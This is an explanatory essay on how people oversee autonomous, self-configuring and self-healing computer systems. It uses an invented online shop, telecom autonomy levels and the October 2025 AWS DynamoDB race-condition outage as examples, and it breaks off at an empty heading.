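# Autonomous, self-configuring and self-healing systems, and how people oversee them

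## What the terms mean and where they come from

Autonomous, self-configuring and self-healing systems are computer systems that make their own operating decisions, change their own settings and repair their own faults while they run. Cloud platforms, telephone networks, power grids and trading systems all contain such software. People design it and set its goals, but they no longer carry out the work, and much of what the software does each day happens without anyone looking. Anyone who oversees or audits such a system needs to know what the software decides, how it changes, and how to tell if it has gone wrong.

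The economist W. Brian Arthur described these properties together in *The second economy* (Arthur, 2011), an essay for the business journal McKinsey Quarterly, which argued that a digital economy was forming underneath the physical one. His first example is airport check-in. Twenty years earlier, a clerk took a paper ticket and registered the passenger. By 2011, the passenger put a card into a machine, and in the three or four seconds before the boarding pass came out, servers in several places checked the flight, the traveller's history and the security records, and began adjusting the seating to balance the aircraft. His other example is freight passing through Rotterdam, where a portal that reads radio tags and servers that reroute the shipment if necessary had replaced people with clipboards.

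Arthur called this economy autonomous, meaning that "human beings may design it but are not directly involved in running ...". He also called it concurrent, self-configuring and, increasingly, self-healing, and explained every term except the last. His subject was growth and employment, and the only downside he discussed was the loss of jobs; he did not consider what happens when the unseen servers make errors. In a sequel, *Where is technology taking the economy?*, Arthur (2017) added that such a system needs no controller at its centre and that its exchanges take place with little or no human awareness. An auditor might take this to mean that there is no central place from which to inspect the system.

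### IBM's campaign and the four aspects of self-management

Much of the engineering vocabulary is ten years older than Arthur's essay and comes from an IBM campaign. Paul Horn, then head of IBM's research division, coined the term "autonomic computing", according to eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing*, and issued a manifesto in October 2001 to accompany a speech to technology executives. The ideas had precedents, and *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) starts its history with a 1997 American military project for soldiers' radios that found their own routes for messages across a battlefield.

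In IBM's *autonomic computing* manifesto, Horn argued that complexity had become the industry's main obstacle. Some operating environments had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers, and by some estimates, supporting a billion internet users would take more than 200 million staff. He cited the telephone network as a precedent, since automatic switching in the 1920s had let it grow without running out of switchboard operators. He conceded the paradox that simplifying administrators' work meant building systems even more complex than the ones they already could not manage.

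Horn's model was the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, breathing and body temperature without conscious effort. He listed eight characteristics of a computing system built on the same lines: it would know its own components, configure itself, optimise itself, recover from faults, protect itself, adjust to its surroundings, work with other makers' equipment through open standards, and hide its complexity from users. He called hiding complexity the ultimate goal, and hoped customers would one day think about their computers about as often as they think about their heartbeat. This aim is attractive for users but makes oversight harder, because an overseer has to check some of the details that are hidden from users.

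Two IBM researchers then turned the campaign into a research programme. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, set out four aspects of what they called self-management:

- Self-configuration: people state what they want in high-level policies, and the system works out the installation and the settings. A new component registers itself and its capabilities, and the other components adjust to it.
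- Self-optimisation: the system keeps tuning its own parameters, of which a large database may have hundreds, to run faster or more cheaply.
- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in software and hardware.
- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks, and against spreading failures that self-healing has not stopped.

Kephart and Chess expected the distinctions between these aspects to blur, and in practice they do. For example, adding servers to a busy website both changes its configuration and improves its performance.

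Their worked example is an accounting system that upgrades itself by installing five new software modules. Within minutes, an automatic tester finds faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the fault. It sends a report to a human developer, who corrects the module. A person therefore still does the last and hardest part, but learns of the fault only after the system has installed, tested and withdrawn the upgrade.

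Kephart and Chess expected such systems to arrive gradually. Software would first collect information for human administrators and later suggest courses of action. As the technology improved and people came to trust it, they would let it make and carry out lower-level decisions, and would keep a smaller number of broader ones for themselves. IBM foresaw a similar shift in repair, with human experts writing the rules at first and the systems later finding new ones. Neither forecast included a test for deciding when the systems deserved that trust. Kephart and Chess did warn that mistakes in setting goals would have much larger consequences, and that parts which keep adapting to one another can become unstable.

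### The four properties in an online shop

An invented online shop will serve as an example for the definitions. It has ten web servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second, and on an ordinary afternoon its customers send 800 requests a second. A load balancer, the component that assigns each request to a server, divides them evenly, so each server handles 80 requests a second and the shop has room for 200 more. Stock levels and orders are stored in a database with three copies, one of which accepts all changes and passes them to the other two. The owners have written a policy, which sets goals and limits for the software that manages the shop. Under this policy, the software must keep each server at or below 90 requests a second and run between ten and twenty servers.

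Autonomy means that the system makes and carries out operating decisions without a person approving each one. For example, on the first day of a sale, demand at an online shop climbs to 1,080 requests a second, more than its ten servers can handle. The managing software starts two more servers, and the load settles at 90 requests a second each. The shop pays for the extra servers without anyone approving the purchase, although its owners approved a limit of twenty servers when they wrote the policy.

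Concurrency means that several parts of the system act during the same period, in an order nobody has fixed in advance. Arthur explained the word as everything happening in parallel, which leaves out the order, the usual source of trouble. Suppose two customers press "buy" on the last pair of boots. Their requests go to different servers, which both contact the database within a few milliseconds, and small network delays determine which customer gets the boots. The managing software is concurrent too. One program may be adding servers while another replaces a broken one and a third installs a new version of the shop's pages.

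Self-configuration means that a system sets and changes its own settings to meet goals that people give it. Each of the two extra servers needs the database's address, the current version of the pages and a place on the load balancer's list. Software supplies all three, and each server's share of the traffic drops from a tenth to a twelfth. Engineers often use a desired state, which is a written description of how the system should be. If the description specifies twelve servers, the managing software keeps making changes until it counts twelve. In this case, a program also changed the number in the description.

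Self-healing means that the system detects its own faults and repairs or works around them without a person. For example, on an ordinary afternoon, one of ten servers fails its health check, an automatic test that determines whether a component stays in service. The load balancer stops sending it requests, the other nine handle about 89 requests each, and a replacement starts. If the database copy that accepts changes fails, software promotes one of the other two copies and sends the work there, which is called failover.

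"Healing" has two meanings here. IBM described it mainly as bringing spare parts into use, and gave restoring service priority over finding the cause. Kephart and Chess also wanted the system to diagnose the fault and patch the software. The shop does only the simpler kind. If its server ran out of memory because of an error in the shop's own code, the replacement runs the same code and will probably fail in the same way. An overseer who hears that a system is self-healing should ask whether it removes faults or only replaces the parts where they appear.

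### The managed system, the managing system and the control loop

The shop's web servers and database are the managed system, the part that does the useful work. The software that monitors and adjusts them is the managing system. Kephart and Chess called these the managed element and the autonomic manager. Weyns (2017) collected several more pairs of names from the literature in *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems*, including "controllable plant" and "controller".

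Danny Weyns, a software engineer at the Catholic University of Leuven, supplied the definition of self-adaptive systems that much later work uses, though he acknowledges that the field has no agreed one. In *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020), he says a system must satisfy two principles to count as self-adaptive. The external principle is that the system can handle changes and uncertainties in its surroundings, itself and its goals with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that it consists of two distinct parts. One part deals with what the users want, such as buying boots. The other is a feedback loop that deals with how well the first part does this, for instance how fast, how cheaply and with how many failures.

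The external principle describes behaviour that an outsider can observe. It does not specify how much autonomy a system must have, as *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) notes, and this is what an overseer cares about most. A shop could satisfy the definition whether its software asks an engineer before every unusual step or runs for a month without an engineer logging in. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023) treats support from operators as optional.

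The internal principle is more useful in practice to an auditor because it identifies which part of the system to examine. A second shop might have recovery code scattered through hundreds of routines. It might behave exactly like the first from outside, but it would have no single component whose records show what changed and why. Weyns's definition excludes this shop. The division is not always so clear in real infrastructure, and an auditor may have to work out which programs do the managing before examining any of them.

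The managing system works through a control loop, a repeated cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and acting. The simplest case is a thermostat, which IBM used to explain feedback control. It compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the furnace on or off. Kephart and Chess drew a fuller version for computing, which engineers now call MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) still describes it as a reference approach and cites a large 2023 survey as evidence that industry widely applies the ideas behind it.

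1. Monitor. Sensors, which here are small measuring programs, report how many requests arrive, how long customers wait for a page, and how much memory and processor time each server uses. The total has reached 1,080 requests a second.
2. Analyse. The managing system compares the measurements with the policy. Ten servers at 90 requests each can carry 900, so the shop is outside its limits and needs a change.
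3. Plan. The software works out what would bring the shop back inside them. Dividing 1,080 by 90 gives twelve servers, which is under the ceiling of twenty, so the plan is to start two.
4. Execute. Effectors, the programs that carry out changes, start the servers and add them to the load balancer's list.

Then the cycle begins again with fresh measurements. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, such as the capacity of a server, the policy, and a record of what the system has already done. The record helps the system avoid repeating an action that hasn't taken effect yet. Suppose the loop runs once a minute and a new server takes three minutes to start. A managing system that counted only running servers would find ten on each of the first three turns and order two more each time, so the shop would end up with sixteen. IBM's 2001 list of open problems included how often a system should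 act, how much delay it can accept between an action and its effect, and how that delay affects stability.

Sometimes the planning step finds no workable plan. If demand reached 2,500 requests a second, even twenty servers at full capacity could serve only 2,000. Weyns requires a managing system to have a fail-safe mode for such cases, in which it offers a reduced service, but he also allows it to ask a person to decide instead. One can tell a good deal about how much the owners have delegated from which option the designers chose and how long the software waits for a reply.

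### Automatic and autonomous

The difference between "automatic" and "autonomous" affects what an overseer has to examine, though people often use the words interchangeably. An automatic system responds to a given event in a fixed way, while an autonomous system chooses among several responses according to a goal. Huebscher and McCann draw a similar distinction between two kinds of policy that people write for managing systems. One kind consists of rules that name an event, a condition and an action. Their example is a rule to add web servers when 95% of servers take longer than two seconds to respond and spare machines are available. The other kind, a goal policy, might state only that the response time should stay under two seconds, leaving the managing system to work out how to achieve that.

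A goal can leave the software a lot of choice, as in an exercise Weyns sets about a news website. When a big story brings a rush of readers, the site could add servers, send simpler pages, or serve paying customers first. Each option might meet a target for response time, but they differ greatly in cost and in who gets worse service. If the goal specifies only response time, the software decides among them.

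Fixed rules look easier to check because a person can read each one and predict what it does, but it is harder to predict how several will work together. Huebscher and McCann describe two groups of servers whose rules both call for more machines when there are not enough for both. Such a conflict may appear only while the system is running. Goal policies classify every situation as either acceptable or unacceptable, so they don't help in choosing the least bad option when no acceptable one is available. Designers can address this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, but the overseer then has to judge the scores.

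The distinction between automatic and autonomous is one of degree, and many systems mix the two. The shop's health check is automatic, while the choice of how to meet a surge in demand could be autonomous. A fixed rule can still do harm, such as taking a healthy server out of service, with no more human approval than a sophisticated planner would need. To audit a fixed rule, a person needs the rule and the measurements that triggered it. Auditing a choice also requires the options the software evaluated and the reason it selected one, and software does not always record these.

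These terms are used too loosely in print to show which kind a given system is. Arthur's essay uses "automatic" in its subtitle but "autonomous" in its text. IBM's own glossary gives "automatic" as one meaning of "autonomic". Huebscher and McCann treat autonomic, self-managing and self-adaptive as interchangeable, and report a continuing debate over whether any of these names fit older components, such as the part of a database that chooses how to run a query. "Elastic" and "auto-tuned" are also used. An overseer therefore has to ask what the software is allowed to choose between.

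### What people lose sight of, and what they need instead

Each of the four properties removes a point where a person used to see or decide something. Before the shop had its managing software, an engineer approved every new server and so knew that demand was rising. Someone typed in the settings and might have noticed a wrong one. Someone was called out when a machine broke, and after the third call in a week would have asked why. Because the same few people did the jobs, they did them one after another, and anybody could reconstruct the order later.

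The losses add up when the properties act together. Suppose the shop's code contains a fault that makes one server fail every night. The managing software replaces the server, configures the new one and adjusts the traffic, perhaps while another program installs an update. Neither the customers nor the engineers notice, so the fault can stay in the code for months.

Failure visibility is how well and how soon the responsible people can tell that something has failed. It is poor in that example, even though the repairs work perfectly. A weekly count of replaced servers would improve it with very little effort.

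Oversight is people's ability to know what the system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. A screen full of charts provides only part of this if the people watching lack the authority or working controls to intervene. Mahdavi Hezavehi distinguishes two roles. A human in the loop takes part in the managing system's work, for instance by approving each action before it happens. A human on the loop observes the running system and acts only when needed. The shop's engineers are on the loop at best, and they are asleep when the system makes a silent repair at night.

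Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain what the system did and bear the consequences. If a faulty sensor reports three times the true demand and the shop runs twenty servers all weekend instead of ten, the owners receive the bill. The engineer who set the limit at twenty, the company that sold the managing software, or whoever maintains the sensor may have to explain what happened. Unless somebody decided beforehand which of them must do so, each can blame the others.

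## Listing the decisions the system makes without a person

A review of a self-managing system starts with a list of every decision the software makes and carries out without a person's approval. The owners may not have such a list, because each new tool tends to automate one more decision and nobody keeps track of them all.

A reviewer can start with permissions, because a program needs them to start servers, edit the load balancer's list or change the database. Permissions show what the software could do. The reviewer also needs the logs to see what it has done so far, but logs alone could miss the program that promotes a database copy, which may not run until the database fails.

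For each decision, the reviewer records what triggers it, what the software does, the largest effect this can have, whether people can undo it, how fast it happens and who can stop it. The table shows these details for five decisions in the online shop, with invented timings.

| Trigger | Action | Largest effect | Can people undo it? | Speed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server fails its health check | The load balancer stops using it, and a replacement starts | A faulty check removes all ten servers and the shop goes offline | Yes, in minutes, but customers lose the requests in progress | Seconds | The engineer on call, by turning the check off |
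| Load rises above 90 requests a second per server | The managing software starts more servers, up to twenty | The shop pays for ten servers it doesn't need until someone notices | Yes, but the money is gone | One minute to decide, three to start a server | The engineer on call, by lowering the ceiling |
| Load falls well below the limit | The managing software shuts servers down, leaving at least ten | A faulty sensor hides a rush, and ten servers face a load meant for twenty | Yes, in a few minutes, but some customers have left | One minute | The engineer on call, by raising the minimum |
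| The database copy that accepts changes stops responding | The software promotes another copy | Recent orders vanish, or two copies accept conflicting changes | Only in part, with staff comparing orders by hand | Half a minute | In practice, nobody |
| A new version of the shop's pages passes its automatic tests | A program installs it on every server | Every customer sees wrong prices | The pages, yes; the sales, perhaps not | Ten minutes | The developer on duty, by pausing the installation |

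A decision's largest possible effect takes the most thought to identify, because people tend to describe what the decision usually does. A health check usually removes one broken server. If the check is faulty, though, nothing in the shop stops it from removing many more. The policy requires at least ten running servers, but a server that fails its check may still be running, so it still counts towards the ten. A removal limit would help by capping how much capacity automation may take out of service at once or in a given time.

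The reviewer will probably have to make this estimate from scratch. Mahdavi Hezavehi studied how self-adaptive systems choose among possible changes and found that most methods consider only the expected benefit. Several also consider the resources a change uses, such as time or energy, but very few estimate the risk.

Whether people can undo a decision depends largely on whether the component it affects holds data. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO on defending ships and aircraft against cyber-attacks, separates stateless components from stateful ones. A stateless component keeps no data that the next request depends on. If it is one of several identical web servers, software can stop and restart it from a clean copy with little harm. A stateful component, such as the shop's database, needs more care.

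A person can stop a decision only if they can respond before the system acts on it. An engineer who gets a message at night may need ten minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem, and by then the software has long since promoted the other database copy. The accurate entry for who can stop this decision is therefore "nobody", even though the engineer has the authority and the password.

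Designers can give a person time to delay an automatic action. Finner and her co-authors did this in OpPic, a demonstration program for steering a vehicle, modelled on naval radar and air traffic control. One component draws a detailed picture of the surroundings and another draws a simpler one as a backup. The defence software regularly restarts each component from a clean copy to remove any intruder, but restarting the detailed picture while someone is steering by it would be dangerous. The design therefore calls for an on-screen countdown before a switch to the backup, which the user can postpone, but not indefinitely. If the user is already steering by the backup, the software treats this as a sign of danger and delays restarting the backup.

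Under that last rule, the shop's software does not start a twenty-first server however many customers are waiting. This is a decision not to act, and such decisions belong in the inventory too. Finner and colleagues give a harder example, in which a ship keeps an important radar running although an attacker has probably got into it. They would allow either tested rules or a person to make that choice.

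### Grading autonomy by function

The inventory of a large system's decisions may have hundreds of rows, so people look for a shorter way to describe how autonomous the system is. An influential early scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, had ten levels along a single dimension, with more control for the computer meaning less for the person. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model with four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The four functions correspond closely to the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps of the control loop.

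Two versions of the shop show why the division helps. In one, software measures the load, works out that the shop needs two more servers and drafts the change, and an engineer presses a button to approve it. In the other, an engineer studies the charts and decides on a change, and a program makes it on every server within seconds. A single scale might place both shops in the middle, even though they can fail in different ways. The first engineer may approve a bad plan out of habit, while the second may make a mistake that the program copies to every server.

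Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose the degree of automation mainly by its effect on the people involved, including their workload and their possible loss of attention and skill. Its reliability and the consequences of its actions came second. The model has had mixed success in predicting the effects on people. In an exchange with Kaber, another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from actual results. An overseer can still use the four functions to describe what software does, but should not infer from that description alone how well the engineers will cope.

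### Levels for telephone networks and cyber defence

The telephone industry has a scale of six levels from TM Forum, an association of network operators and their suppliers. Webb (2025), in *A regional guide to autonomous networks progress*, gives the definitions, which in plainer words are:

- Level 0: people carry out all changing tasks by hand, and the system only helps them monitor the network.
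- Level 1: the system performs a specific, repetitive task that people have set up in advance.
- Level 2: the system runs a complete control loop for certain units in certain conditions, using fixed rules.
- Level 3: in some parts of the network, the system senses changes as they happen and adjusts itself, under policies that can change while it runs.
- Level 4: the system makes decisions across several parts of the network, using predictions and continuous learning.
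- Level 5: the system manages every service and every part of the network throughout its life, including parts that belong to partner companies.

According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), TM Forum bases each level on separate scores for awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent, which means setting the goal. The first four closely match the functions in the 2000 model. At Level 4 the software performs all four while people still help set the goal, but at Level 5 the system sets its own.

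Between February and April 2025, Webb asked 141 people at 91 operators which level their companies had reached and which they were aiming for. The survey had no respondents from China, which many regard as a leader in this field.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by spring 2025 | 12% | 36% | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| Goal for 2026 | 0% | 6% | 25% | 46% | 23% |
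| Goal for 2030 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The goals for 2026 look optimistic. TM Forum's next report, from March 2026, put 21% of respondents at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). In Webb's survey, 69% had hoped to be there by 2026, and 21% said they already were. The respondents were not the same people and the year had barely begun, but the surveys show little sign of rapid progress.

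Progress looks much faster when measured by certificates. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that the number of Level 4 certificates TM Forum had awarded rose in one year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, with 87% of them in Asia. The two sets of figures are compatible because a certificate covers one kind of job in one part of a network, so an operator can hold two certificates and still be at Level 2 or 3 overall.

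Even the overall levels are uncertain, since operators mostly grade themselves. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes TM Forum's evaluation tool, which 45 operators have used since 2024, as a practical self-assessment. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum has found the tool too subjective and is revising it. A study by Accenture placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, while Webb's respondents put the share at 48%. It's hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the choice of companies and how much from the grading.

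Finner and her co-authors use three levels of autonomy for cyber defence. At the low level, the software mainly keeps logs and may take no action that could interfere with operations. At the medium level, it may make some changes itself, such as limited changes to settings, but must inform a person and get approval for several others. At the high level, it acts without approval and may rewrite its own rules. Software that rewrites its rules can add decisions that the reviewer never saw, which would leave the inventory incomplete.

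These levels depend on how much risk the owner accepts and possibly on the current health of the system. The software might therefore have different powers during an attack than on a quiet day. An auditor investigating an incident would need to know which level applied at the time.

### Whether a single level is useful

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) rejected levels of autonomy altogether. The board advises the Secretary of Defense, and its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels. It concluded that levels directed too much attention to the computer and too little to how the computer and its operator work together, and that they implied a vehicle could run at one fixed level for a whole mission. The task force nonetheless thought that the armed forces used too little autonomy.

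Instead of using levels, the Defense Science Board wanted designers to state explicitly which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, and to let the division vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved. A single level would also be inadequate for the shop, because its owners might let software install new pages on an ordinary day but require an engineer's approval during a sale, while letting it add servers without approval at either time.

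Another problem is that published scales rarely agree, as an article in War on the Rocks pointed out soon after the board's report. Telephone companies also have several scales to choose from, and people disagree about how to apply TM Forum's. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today*, Di Piazza of the supplier Blue Planet argues that Level 4 requires automation across several layers of a network, not just of one function. TM Forum, however, awards Level 4 for automating a single job, such as managing faults in the radio network.

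Malaysia's 5G operator, Digital Nasional Berhad, holds a certificate of this kind. It covers three of the five categories of radio network fault that TM Forum assesses, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). The operator says these three account for 98% of daily incidents. An overseer would still ask about the other two categories, because the remaining 2% could include the longest outages or the incidents that affect the most customers.

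The argument for levels is that buyers and regulators have to compare systems. TM Forum notes that it was hard to judge operators' progress before a standard method existed. Bain & Company says that without clear measures, many operators struggle to decide where to invest. A regulator responsible for thirty networks can't study thirty full inventories every year, and a company choosing between two suppliers needs common terms to compare them.

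A level can help a regulator decide which networks to examine first, provided that it comes with the name of the job and the part of the network it covers. The regulator still needs the inventory for the examination itself. Publishing TM Forum's five separate scores would partly answer the board's objection, since they show which functions the software performs.

A certificate's wording can also help identify rows missing from an inventory. NBN Co, the Australian network operator, earned a Level 4 certificate for a system that handles a weather condition that bends radio signals. The system predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause and makes a repair without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News advises readers to ask what falls outside the standard flow, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does.

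### The case for handing decisions over

The strongest argument for autonomy is that people could not do some of this work. A large operator manages equipment from several suppliers across millions of radio cells and service settings, and receives more alarms in a day than control room staff can read. Samant (2026) reports in *Uniform standards, regulatory support key to zero-touch telecom networks* that speakers at an industry congress in India made a similar point about networks growing beyond what people can operate.

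During a winter storm in January 2026, more than a million customers in the United States lost power. T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep as many people connected as possible, according to its chief technology officer. If each adjustment took an engineer five minutes, the work would take 2,500 hours, so without automation T-Mobile would realistically have had to leave most of the antennas as they were.

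Speed matters most when another program is causing the problem, and attackers often automate their attacks. Finner and colleagues estimate that a security team would have to make hundreds of decisions during a single incident. Finner and colleagues want local software to respond immediately by rule while the security team analyses the wider situation more slowly. Requiring a person to approve each local response would remove its speed advantage.

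Operators also report savings in ordinary work. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, which draws on a survey of 125 people at 80 companies, says that some operators think they can resolve 95% of reported faults without human intervention. China Mobile credits Level 4 in its operations centres with cutting both support staff and average repair time by about 30%. A Telkomsel trial in Indonesia improved repair time by 6%. The operators supplied these figures themselves, and an overseer would also want to know how many new faults the automation caused.

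Advocates also argue that people are the main cause of outages. TM Forum attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to mistakes staff make during changes. It expects automation to eliminate many of these mistakes but gives no figures for them. Testing the claim would require knowing how the outages were counted.

Investigators make this kind of count by assigning a cause to each outage that happened. The count leaves out outages that people prevented, for instance when an engineer corrected a wrong setting before it affected customers. It also depends on who assigns the causes. Suppose an engineer at the shop types a wrong database address, and the managing software accepts it and copies it to all ten servers. One investigator might record a human error, and another might blame the software for failing to check the address. If the software had instead generated the wrong address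 from a badly written rule, they could disagree again, because a person wrote the rule.

The share of outages caused by human error also depends on how many changes people make. Suppose that in one year the shop's engineers make 900 changes and cause nine outages, while its software makes 100 changes and causes one. Human error then accounts for 90% of the outages, but both groups cause one outage per hundred changes. Moving all the work to software would not reduce outages unless the software became more reliable with practice. A useful study would report outages per change for similar kinds of change, how long each outage lasted, and how many customers it affected.

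Human error is a plausible reason to automate repetitive changes, where people mistype and skip steps, but the share of outages attributed to human error isn't enough to prove the case. Scale and speed are better reasons to give a decision to software, though they apply to some decisions much more than to others. They clearly justify automating thousands of small antenna adjustments in a storm, but not replacing the shop's pages, since customers will hardly notice if the new version arrives an hour later.

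### Which decisions may run alone

A decision is suitable for software to make alone if its largest possible effect is small, people can reverse it, engineers have tested it well, and the people responsible can see that it happened. At the Indian congress, Anurag Agarwal of Databloc Technologies assumed that autonomous machines would make mistakes, and he wanted safeguards that limit the damage and let people roll the changes back. Another speaker, Atul Joshi of Amazon's cloud business, expected people to keep making the decisions about governance and rules.

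The owners can often limit the effect of a decision and still leave it to the software. In the shop, adding servers is already acceptable because the ceiling of twenty limits the bill. Removing servers becomes acceptable if an engineer has to approve any removal after, say, the first two. The installation program could put new pages on one server first and wait half an hour, so that a wrong price reaches only a tenth of the customers.

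NBN Co's system can automatically withdraw its own repairs, which helps if a repair makes things worse. The withdrawal is another decision the software makes without a person, so it needs its own row in the inventory. The reviewer should also check that the withdrawal still works when other things have changed since the repair, because restoring the old settings may then not be enough to reverse it.

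Promoting a database copy is the hardest of the shop's five decisions. It can lose orders for good, so it fails on both effect and reversibility, but waiting for an engineer would stop all sales. The owners could let the software act alone only when another copy is confirmed to hold every order and the old copy can no longer accept changes. Otherwise, the software would let customers browse but not buy until an engineer decided. The owners have to judge whether they prefer losing some sales this way to risking the loss of orders.

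Testing has to cover the conditions in which the decision will matter. A promotion that worked once on a quiet morning may fail under the load of a sale. Finner and her co-authors call for risk analysis and rigorous testing during design, because a system can do harm by responding excessively or by failing to respond. They also suggest that organisations begin with little autonomy and increase it as the system improves. The shop could have its software recommend promotions for six months, compare the recommendations with what the engineers did, and only then remove the approval step. Owners would need to repeat the tests whenever the decision-making software changes. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that operators are now pushing to use AI agents in their networks. These agents may choose actions that nobody tested.

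A decision is visible only if the software records its trigger, action and result, and a named person receives that record soon enough to use it. A log that nobody reads is not enough. So even though the shop's nightly server replacements are small, reversible and well tested, they should not run unattended until an engineer regularly receives a count of them.

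## Checking what happens when many parts act at once

An inventory describes a system's decisions one at a time, but the software makes many of them during the same period. Programs that each work correctly alone can still cause a failure together. Some failures depend on the order in which the programs act, and others happen because several programs correct the same problem at once.

### Why inspection and ordinary tests miss these faults

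A race condition is a fault that appears only when concurrent actions happen in a particular order. Suppose the shop has one pair of boots left. To sell it, a web server reads the stock count and then, if the count is at least one, records the sale and lowers the count. Two customers press "buy", and two servers each carry out both steps. The four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one server finishes before the other begins, and the shop sells the boots once. In the other four, both servers read the count before either lowers it, and the shop sells the same boots twice. An engineer might find nothing wrong with the code, because it checks the stock before every sale, but another server can read the same count between the check and the sale.

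Longer processes can interleave in far too many orders to inspect. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave their steps in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 orders. Three such processes can do so in 30!/(10! × 10! × 10!) orders, which is more than 5.5 trillion. Even if no two runs followed the same order, a million test runs would cover only about one order in every 5.5 million.

Many runs follow the same order because processes on a quiet test machine run at much the same speed each time. The faulty orders may also occur only with very exact timing. If the shop's servers take five milliseconds between reading the count and lowering it, and the two customers press "buy" at random moments within the same minute, the shop sells the boots twice about once in 6,000 attempts. A tester who tried it a hundred times would probably conclude that the code works.

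A busy system eventually reaches the orders of events that testing missed. If a fault occurs once in ten million updates, a system making one update a minute would run for 19 years on average before failing, but a company running the same software in thirty regions would wait less than eight months. Years of trouble-free operation are therefore weak evidence that a system has no race conditions. The failure can also come at a very bad time, as when a race condition disabled a control room's alarm software before the North American blackout of 2003.

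Even when a test hits a race, people may ignore the result. Craig Howard, an engineer on Amazon's DynamoDB database service, describes a test that might run a million times without hitting the faulty order of events. If it fails once, a developer may press "retry", see it pass, and blame the test machine (*AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated transcript of Howard's talk, published by Kazuya).

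### The AWS outage of October 2025

Howard was speaking about an outage that began with a race condition. It affected AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025, and AWS described it in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. To reach it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numeric address of one of DynamoDB's load balancers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they change whenever AWS adds capacity or equipment fails, so software keeps them up to date.

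One part of this software, the planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists them and the share of traffic each should receive. Another part, the enactor, copies the plan into AWS's DNS service, one name at a time. Before it starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

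Three enactors run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one fails. This redundancy also made the race possible, because a single enactor working through one plan at a time could not have overwritten a newer plan with an older one.

The table follows the order of events in AWS's account, but the plan numbers are invented. A and B are two of the three enactors. The last column shows the plan in use for DynamoDB's main public name in the region.

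| Step | Event | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than plan 99, and starts updating names | 99 |
| 2 | A falls far behind, while the planner writes plans 101 to 150 and the other enactors apply them | 149 |
| 3 | B picks up plan 150, makes the same check, and quickly updates every name | 150 |
| 4 | B starts its clean-up, which deletes all plans before 130 | 150 |
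| 5 | A reaches the main name and writes plan 100 over plan 150 | 100 |
| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 100, and all the addresses disappear | None |

A's check gave the right answer at step 1. By step 5 the result was fifty plans out of date, but A did not check again. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-update flaw, as the blog post *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) points out.

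The enactors did have a lock, which lets only one of them update a given name at a time. The lock worked properly, according to Howard, but it did not check whether an enactor's plan was still current when its turn came. An enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again, and normally all three fail equally often. This time one failed repeatedly and fell far behind while waiting. AWS's written account had mentioned only "unusually high delays", which Howard conceded was too vague.

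The main name now had an empty address record. Lookups returned an empty answer without an error message, so programs had no address to connect to.

The next plan should have repaired the record, but a feature for undoing bad updates prevented this. Whenever an enactor installs a plan, it also saves a pointer to the previous plan so that an operator can go back to it. The two changes form a transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. After the deletion there was no previous plan to save. The enactor's code could not handle this case, so every later update failed. Adding more enactors would not have helped, since they would all have run the same code.

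The fault occurred at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source at 12:38 am and restored them by hand at 2:25 am. Some customers could not connect until 2:40 am because their systems were still using stored DNS answers, and other AWS services had problems until the afternoon of 20 October.

AWS then disabled the planner and enactors worldwide. By Howard's timeline, this was complete at 5:38 am, before the engineers had identified the exact race condition. They knew that every region ran the same software and that any of them could fail next. With the automation off, the other regions kept their existing records. The engineers had a fix by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October.

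### What would have stopped it

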